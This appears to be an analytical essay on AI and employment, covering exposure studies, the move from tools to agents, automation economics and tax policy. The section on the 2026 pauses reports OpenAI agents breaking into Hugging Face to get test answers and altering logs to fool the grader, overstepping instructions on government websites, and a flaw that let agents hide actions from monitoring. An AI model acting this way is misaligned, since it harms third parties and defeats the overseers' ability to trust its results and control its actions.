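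The pandemic also makes the timing of the decline harder to interpret. By mid-2020, employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so the first 13 points of the fall only reversed that rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the reversal was complete by November 2022 and that the fall then continued for more than three years. They also acknowledge that Frank and colleagues found exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. They present their own results as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect.

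### What the comparisons can identify

Exposure studies compare occupations that AI could affect a great deal with occupations it could affect less. They can detect a divergence between the two groups, but they can't measure an effect that all occupations share, and they don't observe whether a particular firm uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to partly make up for the missing data on use by grouping American states by how much their residents use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19 per cent. This is consistent with an effect of AI, though those states differ from others in many ways.

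The size of the gap may also be specific to firms that use ADP, which are larger than average. In ADP's records, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference was 2.2 points and could have been due to chance. The two sources show similar results for professional, information and financial services, but opposite results for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of this, and young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside ADP's sample. The 19 per cent figure therefore should not be applied to the whole American economy, even though Tucker (2026), in a Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern by age and industry in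 government records.

Other economists compare firms or workers that adopt AI with those that don't. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) did this with Danish register data and found small effects. These comparisons use data on actual AI use, but adopters may have been growing faster anyway. They can also show job gains that come from taking business from other firms. If a firm that adopts AI hires ten people after taking customers from a rival that dismisses 15, AI appears to raise employment even though five jobs have disappeared. The Danish study covers chatbots and predates the agents of 2026, so it can't rule out effects from systems that finish a task on their own.

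The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. An average across workers who already have jobs could stay flat while firms stop hiring beginners.

### Experienced workers and beginners

The closest thing to a direct test of premise 2, that tools complement workers, combines the payroll records with Anthropic's classes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much of the Claude use related to each occupation was automation and how much was augmentation, and estimated the two relationships together. The figures show how much faster or slower employment grew where each kind of use was one standard deviation more common:

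| Age of workers | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 points |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 point |
| 41–49 | −0.8 points | +2.4 points |
| 50 and over | −0.6 points | +1.5 points |

The declines are concentrated among the young and where people use AI to automate. The gains from augmentation are statistically clear only for workers aged 41 to 49, with weaker evidence for those over 50. These estimates use Anthropic's data from early 2025. With later data, the pattern for automation is nearly the same, but the small, uncertain gain from augmentation for the youngest workers becomes an equally uncertain loss of 1.0 point.

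This supports premise 2 more strongly for experienced workers than for beginners. It also has the same weakness as the classes, which don't show whose work the AI replaced. An occupation may look safe because its members use AI to do work they once gave to people in another occupation.

The difference by age is probably because experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. Employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on such tacit knowledge, even after accounting for education. Pay data support the premise less, since average base pay among people who stayed at the same firm grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. However, employers may take years to adjust salaries, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

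Anthropic's own staff show the same division, though they use AI much more heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees worked with interactively logged six hours for every hour of human work. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. People who can direct agents are the bottleneck, which makes their time more valuable.

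Beginners gained less. The share of junior technical positions in Anthropic's hiring fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and Wilmers and colleagues find that hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy over technical expertise. The number of junior hires may not have fallen, since 9 per cent of 300 is as many people as 27 per cent of 100. Anthropic also develops and sells the technology, so other firms may not follow the same path.

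Much of this AI is still a tool in the sense that people direct it, but it may leave fewer jobs for beginners. A senior engineer with a good assistant may not need a junior colleague, just as AI did much of what a second person would have added in the Procter & Gamble experiment. Keeping AI under human control protects the senior engineer's role without creating an opening for a junior engineer.

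### What low adoption hides

The effect on total employment depends on how widely AI is used as well as on what it does to the jobs it reaches, so the small effect so far doesn't show that fears about AGI are exaggerated. Suppose agents reduce employment by 20 per cent at firms that use them for whole jobs, and these firms employ 5 per cent of all workers. Total employment falls by 1 per cent if nobody finds work elsewhere. A much weaker technology that reduces employment by 2 per cent at firms with half of all workers has the same effect, so aggregate data can't distinguish between the two.

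Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is counted. The Census Bureau estimates that 22 per cent of American firms used AI in July 2026, but a corner shop and a large bank each count as one firm. In surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, close to half of workers use generative AI. Neither figure shows how much of the work AI does. Anthropic finds that in about 49 per cent of occupations, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. But using a large public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models, Somerstep and colleagues estimate that people use AI for three-quarters or more of the tasks in only 0.4 per cent of occupations. An early Anthropic study put that figure at 4 per cent. Even these figures include a task once enough conversations involve it, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI.

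In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment depends heavily on how much work AI does. In the modest scenario, AI does only 4 per cent of all work, and unemployment barely rises. In the extreme one, AI does about 30 per cent, and unemployment among office and professional workers reaches 17.9 per cent, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026) reports. Under either scenario, one would expect weak effects today because the economy still uses little AI.

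Wider adoption would make the data a better test of current systems, but still a poor test of AGI. Korinek and Suh's example of a sudden wage collapse showed that workers can do well until machines can do most tasks. Strong employment today is therefore not evidence against premise 3, that AGI substitutes for workers. The fall in junior hiring doesn't prove the premise either, because employers can stop hiring beginners for a few routine tasks without being any closer to replacing experienced staff.

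The reason firms use so little AI also matters. If they hold back because agents make too many mistakes, AGI would remove the obstacle, and adoption could speed up suddenly. But if the reason is that reorganising a business takes years, AGI would face much of the same delay.

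## Competitive pressure toward full automation

Low adoption so far doesn't show that firms will stop at tools once agents become reliable. Premise 4 begins by claiming that markets will not choose tools over AGI on their own. If that is right, tools could lose even if most people would prefer them, because individual firms make the choice and each has to keep up with its rivals.

### How a tool becomes an agent

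Sometimes a single instruction separates a tool from an agent. More than a decade ago Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that both start by calculating which action would best achieve a goal. A tool then shows its answer to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky concluded that AGI in "tool mode" could be extremely useful and far safer, since programmers can pick the safer version. But because the difference is so small, anyone who has a good tool may also be able to turn it into an agent with little extra work.

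The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to turn tool AIs into agents. He uses "tool" more narrowly than Aguirre, to mean a system that only supplies information while people approve and carry out every action.

Part of Gwern's argument is about speed. Suppose a machine takes ten seconds to work out a trade and a person takes another ten to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the machine later needs only one second, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. Better AI therefore increases the benefit of removing people, even if their judgment is as good as before. Gwern thinks the gain in speed may justify an agent that is worse in other respects. He also notes that profitable high-frequency trading firms can't keep many people in the loop, which makes it hard to step in when software goes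 wrong. In 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, ran up ruinous losses before staff could stop it.

If a laboratory experiment runs for a week and a scientist needs an hour to approve it, removing the approval step saves about 0.6 per cent of the time. The laboratory would also avoid paying her for that hour, but that is a small saving for the loss of a useful check. The pressure to automate fully should be strongest in work such as trading, where every other step is almost instant.

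Gwern also argues that agents learn better. Researchers who check a clinical trial's results as they arrive can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would require. Similarly, an AI system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think can learn more from the same amount of computing. Gwern adds that the best agent can't perform worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

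Gwern accepts that this point assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The point also compares only performance, leaving out any harm the agent does. Many of the choices on his list happen inside the system, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and people can stay in charge of a system that makes such choices. A chemistry program that proposes the most informative experiment and waits for a chemist's approval would keep most of the learning advantage. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against tools that may only answer questions, but weaker against Aguirre's tools, which may act within guaranteed limits.

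Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### The limit of human hours

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that full automation scales better than tools that assist workers. If a firm gives a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, a human still has to be in every room. If it builds robots that need no human, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They argue that the same logic applies to almost any job.

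The number of rooms that a firm can clean with tools is

rooms = human hours available / human hours needed per room

A cleaner who needs half an hour per room can clean 16 rooms in an eight-hour day. If a robot does the cleaning and she spends one minute checking each room, she can handle 480. Her time still limits the number of rooms, but the firm needs one person where it used to need 30. A tool that operates at nearly the scale of an agent therefore has nearly the same effect on jobs.

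The firm will pay for the last minute of human attention as long as it prevents more damage than it costs, which is 50 cents at a wage of $30 an hour. Finding the people can also be difficult. Gwern mentions that the United States Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without really reviewing them.

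Barnett and colleagues conclude that companies that refuse to automate will struggle, that countries that refuse will fall far behind, and that full automation is therefore inevitable. This conclusion depends on two claims, that agents will be more profitable than tools and that nobody can hold back from full automation if they are. Firms might automate even when they would all be richer if they held back.

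### Two firms that both lose

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this possibility. Workers in the model are also customers, so a firm that lays off its staff reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own.

The simplest version has two firms. Each employs 100 people at $1,000 a week. AI could do each job for $600, so a firm that replaces everybody saves $40,000. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the two firms' products, and a laid-off worker recovers a quarter of her old pay through a new job or benefits. Each layoff therefore reduces weekly sales by

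0.8 × (1 − 0.25) × $1,000 = $600

The firms share all sales equally, so each loses $300 whichever of them made the layoff. Other customers spend $100,000 a week, which leaves each firm a profit of $30,000 before any layoffs. The table gives weekly profits, with firm A's first:

| | B keeps its staff | B replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its staff | $30,000 / $30,000 | $0 / $40,000 |
| A replaces its staff | $40,000 / $0 | $10,000 / $10,000 |

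Whether or not B replaces its staff, A earns $10,000 more by replacing its own. B faces the same choice, so both firms replace everybody and their profits fall from $30,000 to $10,000. The 200 workers lose $150,000 a week between them. A promise to keep staff would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

With N firms, a saving of s per job and lost sales of ℓ per layoff, the dilemma exists if

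ℓ / N < s < ℓ

In the example, the $400 that AI saves per job lies between the $300 in sales that a layoff costs the firm itself and the $600 it costs both firms together. If AI saved less than $300 per job, neither firm would automate. If it saved more than $600, automation would raise both firms' profits, and only the workers would lose. The firms' dilemma also disappears if laid-off workers recover more than half of their old pay, because each layoff then costs less in sales than it saves. A single owner of both firms would keep the staff, because it would bear the whole $600. Two separate firms would also keep their staff if they had to pay a tax of $300 per automated job, the amount each layoff costs the other firm. More competition makes the problem worse, because with ten firms, each bears only $60 of the $600.

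Better AI doesn't solve the problem in the model either. If machines also produce more than people do, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but no firm gains any because they all do the same.

The example overstates the dilemma, because real workers spend only a small part of their pay on any one industry's products, so layoffs in that industry barely reduce its own sales. The model fits better if most of the economy automates at once. Although the two firms lose sales, they still produce as much as before, and their prices fall by 46 per cent, so customers with other sources of income get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for owners who spend some of their profits on the industry's products, and find that this shrinks the effect but can't remove it when a layoff costs more in sales than it saves. They leave out a central bank, which could support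 spending by cutting interest rates.

They call their result a "structural vulnerability" and don't claim it is already happening. The evidence for it would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, and they acknowledge that job losses have not reached the necessary scale.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite two other recent models in which too much automation occurs for different reasons. In Beraja and Zorzi (2025), displaced workers can't borrow while they look for new jobs, and firms ignore that hardship. In Bastani and Cachon (2025), motivating people to check AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. These problems would add to the tax advantages and other excess incentives that Brynjolfsson describes.

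None of this implies *full* automation, because markets can automate too much and still leave people a good deal of work. In the layoff model, firms stop partway when each further task is harder to automate than the last. In one illustration, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

### Whether societies can hold back

Mechanize's founders claim much more broadly that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They point out that two inventors working an ocean apart discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that stopping one inventor achieves little, but they don't show that a society is unable to refuse an invention.

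Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. He also notes that the claim narrows over the essay, so that by the end only technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" are unstoppable. Drago considers this version unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any technology that people gave up that its advantage must not have been decisive.

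His objection is fair if nobody can judge the advantage in advance. But people often can, at least roughly, so the historical cases that Barnett and colleagues discuss are still informative. Besides the attempts of Catholic monarchies to control printing and of Britain to keep its industrial machinery at home, they cover four more recent technologies:

| Technology | What happened | Kind of restraint |
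|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed human clone in the generation since it became feasible | Abstention so far |
| Nuclear power | Regulation held back new plants in the United States | Partial restraint |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, and many others could build them | Partial restraint |
| Strong encryption | American controls collapsed within five years | Short delay |

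Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but answer that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so giving it up for one generation was easy. This is a good reason not to find the example of cloning very reassuring, since AGI could provide an advantage within months.

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that societies could restrain nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. If tool AI could deliver most of what AGI would, it would be a similar substitute, and by Mechanize's own reasoning a society could do without AGI. Whether the nuclear case helps their opponents therefore depends on premise 1, which Barnett and colleagues assume is false when they write that agents will provide "immense utility that mere AI tools cannot".

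Treaties, alliances and inspections have limited who has nuclear weapons, even though the weapons have no close substitute and no treaty has abolished them. Germany and Japan could build them but have not, and South Africa dismantled its own. Limiting who has AGI to the same degree would achieve less, because a single company that built it could sell the AGI's labour to the whole world. Nuclear weapons also earn their owners no revenue, so governments lose no income by giving them up.

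In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government. The attempt failed because encryption is software that anyone can copy. Governments have a better chance of controlling the training of advanced AI models, because it requires large data centres, which are harder to hide. But once a developer publishes a finished model, controlling its use becomes much more like controlling encryption.

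Drago's example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it before it could compete, manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply as sales grew, and it now competes with fossil fuels. He hopes that tools will follow the same path, since people who fear replacement will pay for technology that keeps them employable. He also argues that AI depends on very few researchers, so their choice of employer matters, and he says that one of them turned down a billion dollars from Meta.

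The comparison with solar power has a weakness. A solar farm and a coal plant sell the same electricity, so solar power only had to become cheaper. A tool also needs a user, whose wage doesn't fall as manufacturers gain experience. Even if the tool were free, a person who earned $30 an hour would lose to an agent that did the same work for $10, so she has to contribute something the agent can't. Drago recognises that time matters too, because people who have lost their incomes can't buy tools. He doesn't guarantee that his approach will work.

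Both sides have a commercial interest. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and Drago's company builds AI models that work for individual people. Drago also quotes Barnett's estimate of about a one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence level within 20 years. Someone who believes this and still wants to speed up automation must think that automation is unavoidable or that its other benefits are enormous, and Barnett and his co-founders claim both.

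The importance of the inevitability claim depends on what opponents of AGI are asking for. Permanent abstention would require every capable country and company to hold back forever, and history gives little reason to expect that. Partial restraint, in which society allows agents for some purposes and requires a person for others, has many precedents. A delay is the least demanding option, and Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They therefore accept that much of what Aguirre wants may be possible, because his fallback position is to build AGI once it is safe. A 20-year delay would also protect workers for most of their careers.

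### The pauses of 2026

Companies that build AI compete differently from the firms that use it. Much of the reward goes to whoever has the best model, so a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Revenue has grown quickly, and investors are paying for more growth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, the largest sum in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The companies' goals also go well beyond tools. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) recounts that OpenAI divides AI development into five stages, ending with a system that can function as an entire organisation.

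Even so, some of these companies slowed down in 2026, mainly after their agents did unauthorised things. In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Its agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they expected to find the test answers there. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that they then altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. OpenAI halted development of its models. It paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

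Employees had already asked for a way to slow the whole industry. In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and legal means to control the pace, but did not ask anyone to stop. The letter is good evidence that people at these companies feel unable to drop out of the race on their own, and that many of them would accept a rule that bound everyone.

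In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Huamani and Chan observe that any company could have slowed down at any time, and that the proposals depend on rivals or governments acting together. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure. President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" to keep America's lead over China, and Sytsma estimates that having self-copying agents a year sooner would be worth more than half of a year's GDP.

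OpenAI ended its second training pause on 1 October, after 11 days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the alignment of its next model. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead by pausing for six weeks.

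Sceptics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic so much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have started, and that it kept releasing products. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds were buying them that day for unrelated reasons. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay. However, Anthropic had already listed a delay among the risks in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

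Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, so that others copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, raises a more basic objection to this strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that the company has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that this encourages its rivals to race as well.

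The pauses refute the strongest version of the inevitability claim, since companies with a lot to lose did hold back for a while. They are much weaker evidence for tool AI, because the longest delay Amodei announced is only weeks long, and a company that delays its next general, autonomous model still intends to build it. Amodei himself thinks only a law can ensure wide compliance. Such a law would solve the problem that defeats the two firms in the example, but an agreement among rivals to hold back can also protect them from competition. The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel because new companies would struggle to afford compliance.

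### What an incident costs the firm

Autonomy is less profitable if a firm has to pay for the damage its agents do. Suppose agents that act without human approval save a firm $2 million a year. They also have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 million of damage, and human approval would prevent it. The firm's expected cost is

chance of an accident × damage × share that the firm pays

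| Situation | Expected cost per year | More profitable for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays a tenth of the damage | $0.5 million | No approval |
| Firm pays for everything | $5 million | Human approval |
| Firm is liable for everything but owns only $100 million | $1 million | No approval |
| Firm pays for everything, and the chance falls to 0.25% | $1.25 million | No approval |

As in the earlier reviewer example, full liability makes a firm keep a person only until agents become safe enough. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying the damages doesn't have even that incentive, unless the law requires it to buy insurance. Full liability also gives firms a reason to spend money on making agents safer.

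OpenAI's response to its incidents fits this pattern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost training time, had to do a good deal of repair work, and had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI kept using autonomous agents, but blocked their internet access and had teams of them try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

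The legal risk is harder to judge. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with President Trump, but it contains no penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contained their agents and what they disclosed. An investigation can end without a penalty, so firms cannot yet tell from it what an incident will cost them.

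Hadfield and Koh also note that modern training methods leave an agent's goals opaque even to its makers. As a result, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an accident. Insurers usually charge more for risks they can't estimate, which would favour tools while the uncertainty lasts.

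## Policies to favour AI that assists workers

Liability keeps people in charge only until agents become safe, so a government that wants lasting demand for human work needs other policies. The second half of premise 4 is that such policies can succeed. Economists have proposed several, most of which governments could adopt whether or not anybody builds AGI.

### When steering is worth the cost

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when a government should accept lower output in exchange for technology that raises the demand for labour. A government that could move money between people at no cost never should, because it could let firms choose whichever technology produces most and then share out the income. If it can't transfer money at all, influencing technology is its only way to raise workers' incomes, so it should give up some output as long as an extra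 dollar is worth more to workers than to the owners of capital.

In one of their models, machines do a fraction m of all tasks and people do the rest:

Y = (K / m)^m × (L / (1 − m))^(1 − m)

Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Workers receive a fraction 1 − m of the income. Suppose there are 40 machines and 60 workers. Output is highest when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, because every task then gets the same amount of work. If the government holds automation below that level, machines crowd into too few tasks and output falls, but workers get a larger share:

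| Tasks that machines do | Output | Workers' income | Output lost per extra dollar for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100.00 | $60.00 | – |
| 35% | $99.50 | $64.70 | $0.11 |
| 30% | $97.90 | $68.50 | $0.42 |
| 20% | $91.30 | $73.00 | $1.47 |
| 10% | $79.70 | $71.80 | Workers lose too |

The first reduction in automation costs almost nothing, because firms only slightly prefer machines to workers for the last few tasks they automate. Each further reduction costs more, and if automation falls below about 15 per cent, even workers are worse off.

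In practice, transferring money wastes some of it, because transfers require administration and discourage work and investment. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) account for this waste in a later version of the paper. Roughly, a government should steer until the output it gives up for one more dollar of workers' income equals the waste from transferring a dollar. The government in the example should stop at 35 per cent if transfers waste 25 cents per dollar, but at about 39 per cent if they waste only 5 cents, and then rely mostly on transfers.

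The case for steering also depends on how good machines are. In the latest version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology devalues labour, but shrink beyond a critical point, after which governments should redistribute more instead. An example based on their model of a robot tax suggests why. Robots in the model are perfect substitutes for workers, so the wage equals the cost of an hour of robot time plus any tax on it. If a robot costs $10 an hour and the tax is $5, the wage is $15. If the robot's cost falls to $1, keeping the wage at $15 requires a tax of $14, although an hour of human work now saves only $1 of robot time. The government could instead pay the worker the other $14 directly, without making everything that robots produce more expensive.

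Steering AI towards assisting workers can sometimes raise output as well as wages. Suppose a firm pays workers $40 an hour because it depends on their specialised knowledge, though they could earn only $25 elsewhere. A machine that does their work for $35 an hour saves the firm $5, but the economy loses $10 because it spends $35 to free labour worth $25. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

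### The tax on a worker and the tax on a machine

The American tax code already encourages automation by taxing labour more heavily than software and equipment. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax rate on labour is between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s, and to 5 per cent after the reforms of 2017. About half of the decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment from taxable profits.

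Suppose a task occupies one worker for a year, and she would do it for $42,000 after tax. A machine that could do the same task costs $200,000, loses $40,000 of its value each year and has to earn its investors $16,000 a year after tax. Labour tax applies to everything the firm pays the worker, while the tax on the machine applies only to the investors' return.

| Tax on labour | Tax on the machine's return | Yearly cost of the worker | Yearly cost of the machine |
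|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $42,000 | $56,000 |
| 30% | 5% | $60,000 | $56,800 |
| 30% | 30% | $60,000 | $62,900 |
| 18.22% | 26.65% | $51,400 | $61,800 |

Replacing the worker uses $56,000 of resources to save $42,000 of labour. The firm still replaces her under the tax rates in the second row, which are close to the American system after 2017, but it keeps her if the rates are equal.

The last row uses the tax rates that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider optimal. They favour a lower rate on labour because imperfections in the labour market already hold employment below the best level. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent, raise employment by 4.02 per cent and add 0.78 percentage points to the labour share. The welfare gain would be modest, equivalent to a 0.38 per cent rise in consumption.

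If Congress won't change the existing rates, they propose a separate automation tax of 10.15 per cent on the use of machines for tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. A firm would then automate such a task only if the machine cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 per cent. In the second row the machine saves about 5 per cent, so the firm would keep the worker. They estimate that this tax would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. The tax would work better alongside a small cut in the general tax on capital, which would encourage firms to use more machines where machines are clearly superior.

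Critics dispute how much harm automation does. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo regard self-checkout machines as a technology that displaces cashiers without making shops much more productive. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this ignores the other work those cashiers can do. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) rejects a related MIT report's comparison of the two tax burdens and argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. The strength of the Tax Foundation's objection depends on whether displaced workers soon find equally productive jobs or many of them stay unemployed. ITIF's argument counts more against a general tax on machinery than against an automation tax that comes with a cut in other taxes on capital.

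Tax reform affects the choice between a person and a machine only when their costs are close. An AI agent that did the same work for $5,000 a year would be far cheaper than the worker in every row. Correcting the tax bias could prevent a good deal of pointless automation, but it would not stop a cheap AGI from replacing her.

### Using public money to shape AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson include a more neutral tax code among nine policies for encouraging pro-worker AI. Their most concrete proposals concern healthcare and education, where the government pays much of the cost. Public insurance covered 43 per cent of America's $4.9 trillion of health spending in 2023, and 92 per cent of school spending is public. Federal and state governments could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy systems that meet those goals, and adjust what public insurance pays for care by nurse practitioners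 who use AI.

One proposed system would read pupils' weekly quizzes, work out what each child finds difficult, and suggest groups and lesson plans to the teacher. It would probably work better with more teachers to take the groups, so a school that bought it might want to hire more.

They give two precedents for this use of public money. In 2009 the HITECH Act introduced payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About 10 per cent of hospitals had such records beforehand, and nearly all had them within a decade. The E-Rate programme, set up under a 1996 law, subsidises internet access for schools and libraries. By 2021, 95 per cent of public-school classrooms had Wi-Fi.

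These programmes are good evidence that subsidies can spread a technology quickly, but much weaker evidence that a government can control how it affects jobs. A hospital can use electronic records to help its nurses or to monitor them. To control the effect on staff, governments would have to make payments conditional on it and check it.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want research grants for designing AI that works well with people. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they think is enough to make a difference. Anthropic alone raised about 27 times as much when it listed its shares, so public grants can't redirect the whole industry. Grants could still achieve a lot in a field that companies neglect. The government could also offer prizes for systems that perform well, so that officials don't have to choose a design in advance.

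Other proposals would change who has power over the technology. Stricter antitrust enforcement would help start-ups that don't want to build what the dominant companies will buy. Unions and other organisations could press for limits on intrusive monitoring. The law could also give workers more control over the use of their expertise to train AI. This would help the experienced support workers whose conversations were used to train an assistant to do part of their job.

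The last proposal is to loosen occupational licensing. This would let nurse practitioners who use AI do more of what doctors do. It might lower prices for patients, but it would also make doctors' expertise less valuable.

### Policies tested across many futures

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so a policy that suits one forecast may do badly if the forecast is wrong. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how strongly tasks complemented each other. He judged the combinations partly by "regret", the gap between a combination's result and the best result any of them achieved in the same future.

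The model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves the machines in processes that firms have already automated. A shop's first self-checkout is horizontal, and a faster scanner for that checkout is vertical.

The best-performing policy combinations all strongly encourage vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depends mainly on how difficult new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Sytsma suggests moderately restraining horizontal automation if the goal is to manage inequality while at least maintaining historical growth. Very fast growth is harder to achieve because it requires particular technological conditions as well as the right policy.

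Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion in a different model. If capital and labour complement each other, innovations that make capital more productive raise wages more than innovations that make workers more productive. For example, if every bus needs a driver, better and cheaper buses increase the demand for drivers, while a device that lets one driver operate two buses may reduce it. A government that subsidised AI because it "augments" workers could therefore lower their pay.

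Neither model supports stopping horizontal automation altogether, and doing so could be very expensive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost most of their productivity growth if they had automated no new tasks after 1950.

### Can officials tell the difference?

If a policy is to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, someone has to tell the two apart, preferably before the technology is in use. Even economists who want to steer technology disagree about existing products. Korinek and Stiglitz cite navigation software as AI that helps workers, because it lets people with little local knowledge work as drivers. But ride-hailing, which relies on such software, fails Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's test for pro-worker technology.

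Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also describe two systems that probably use similar technology. Empowerment Companion guides low-paid cleaners through their work and checks the results, with the aim of giving them more autonomy. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The economists consider only the first potentially pro-worker, and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They admit they can't predict whether employers would make more money by using Empowerment Companion to control workers too. An official who approved it for a subsidy would face the same uncertainty.

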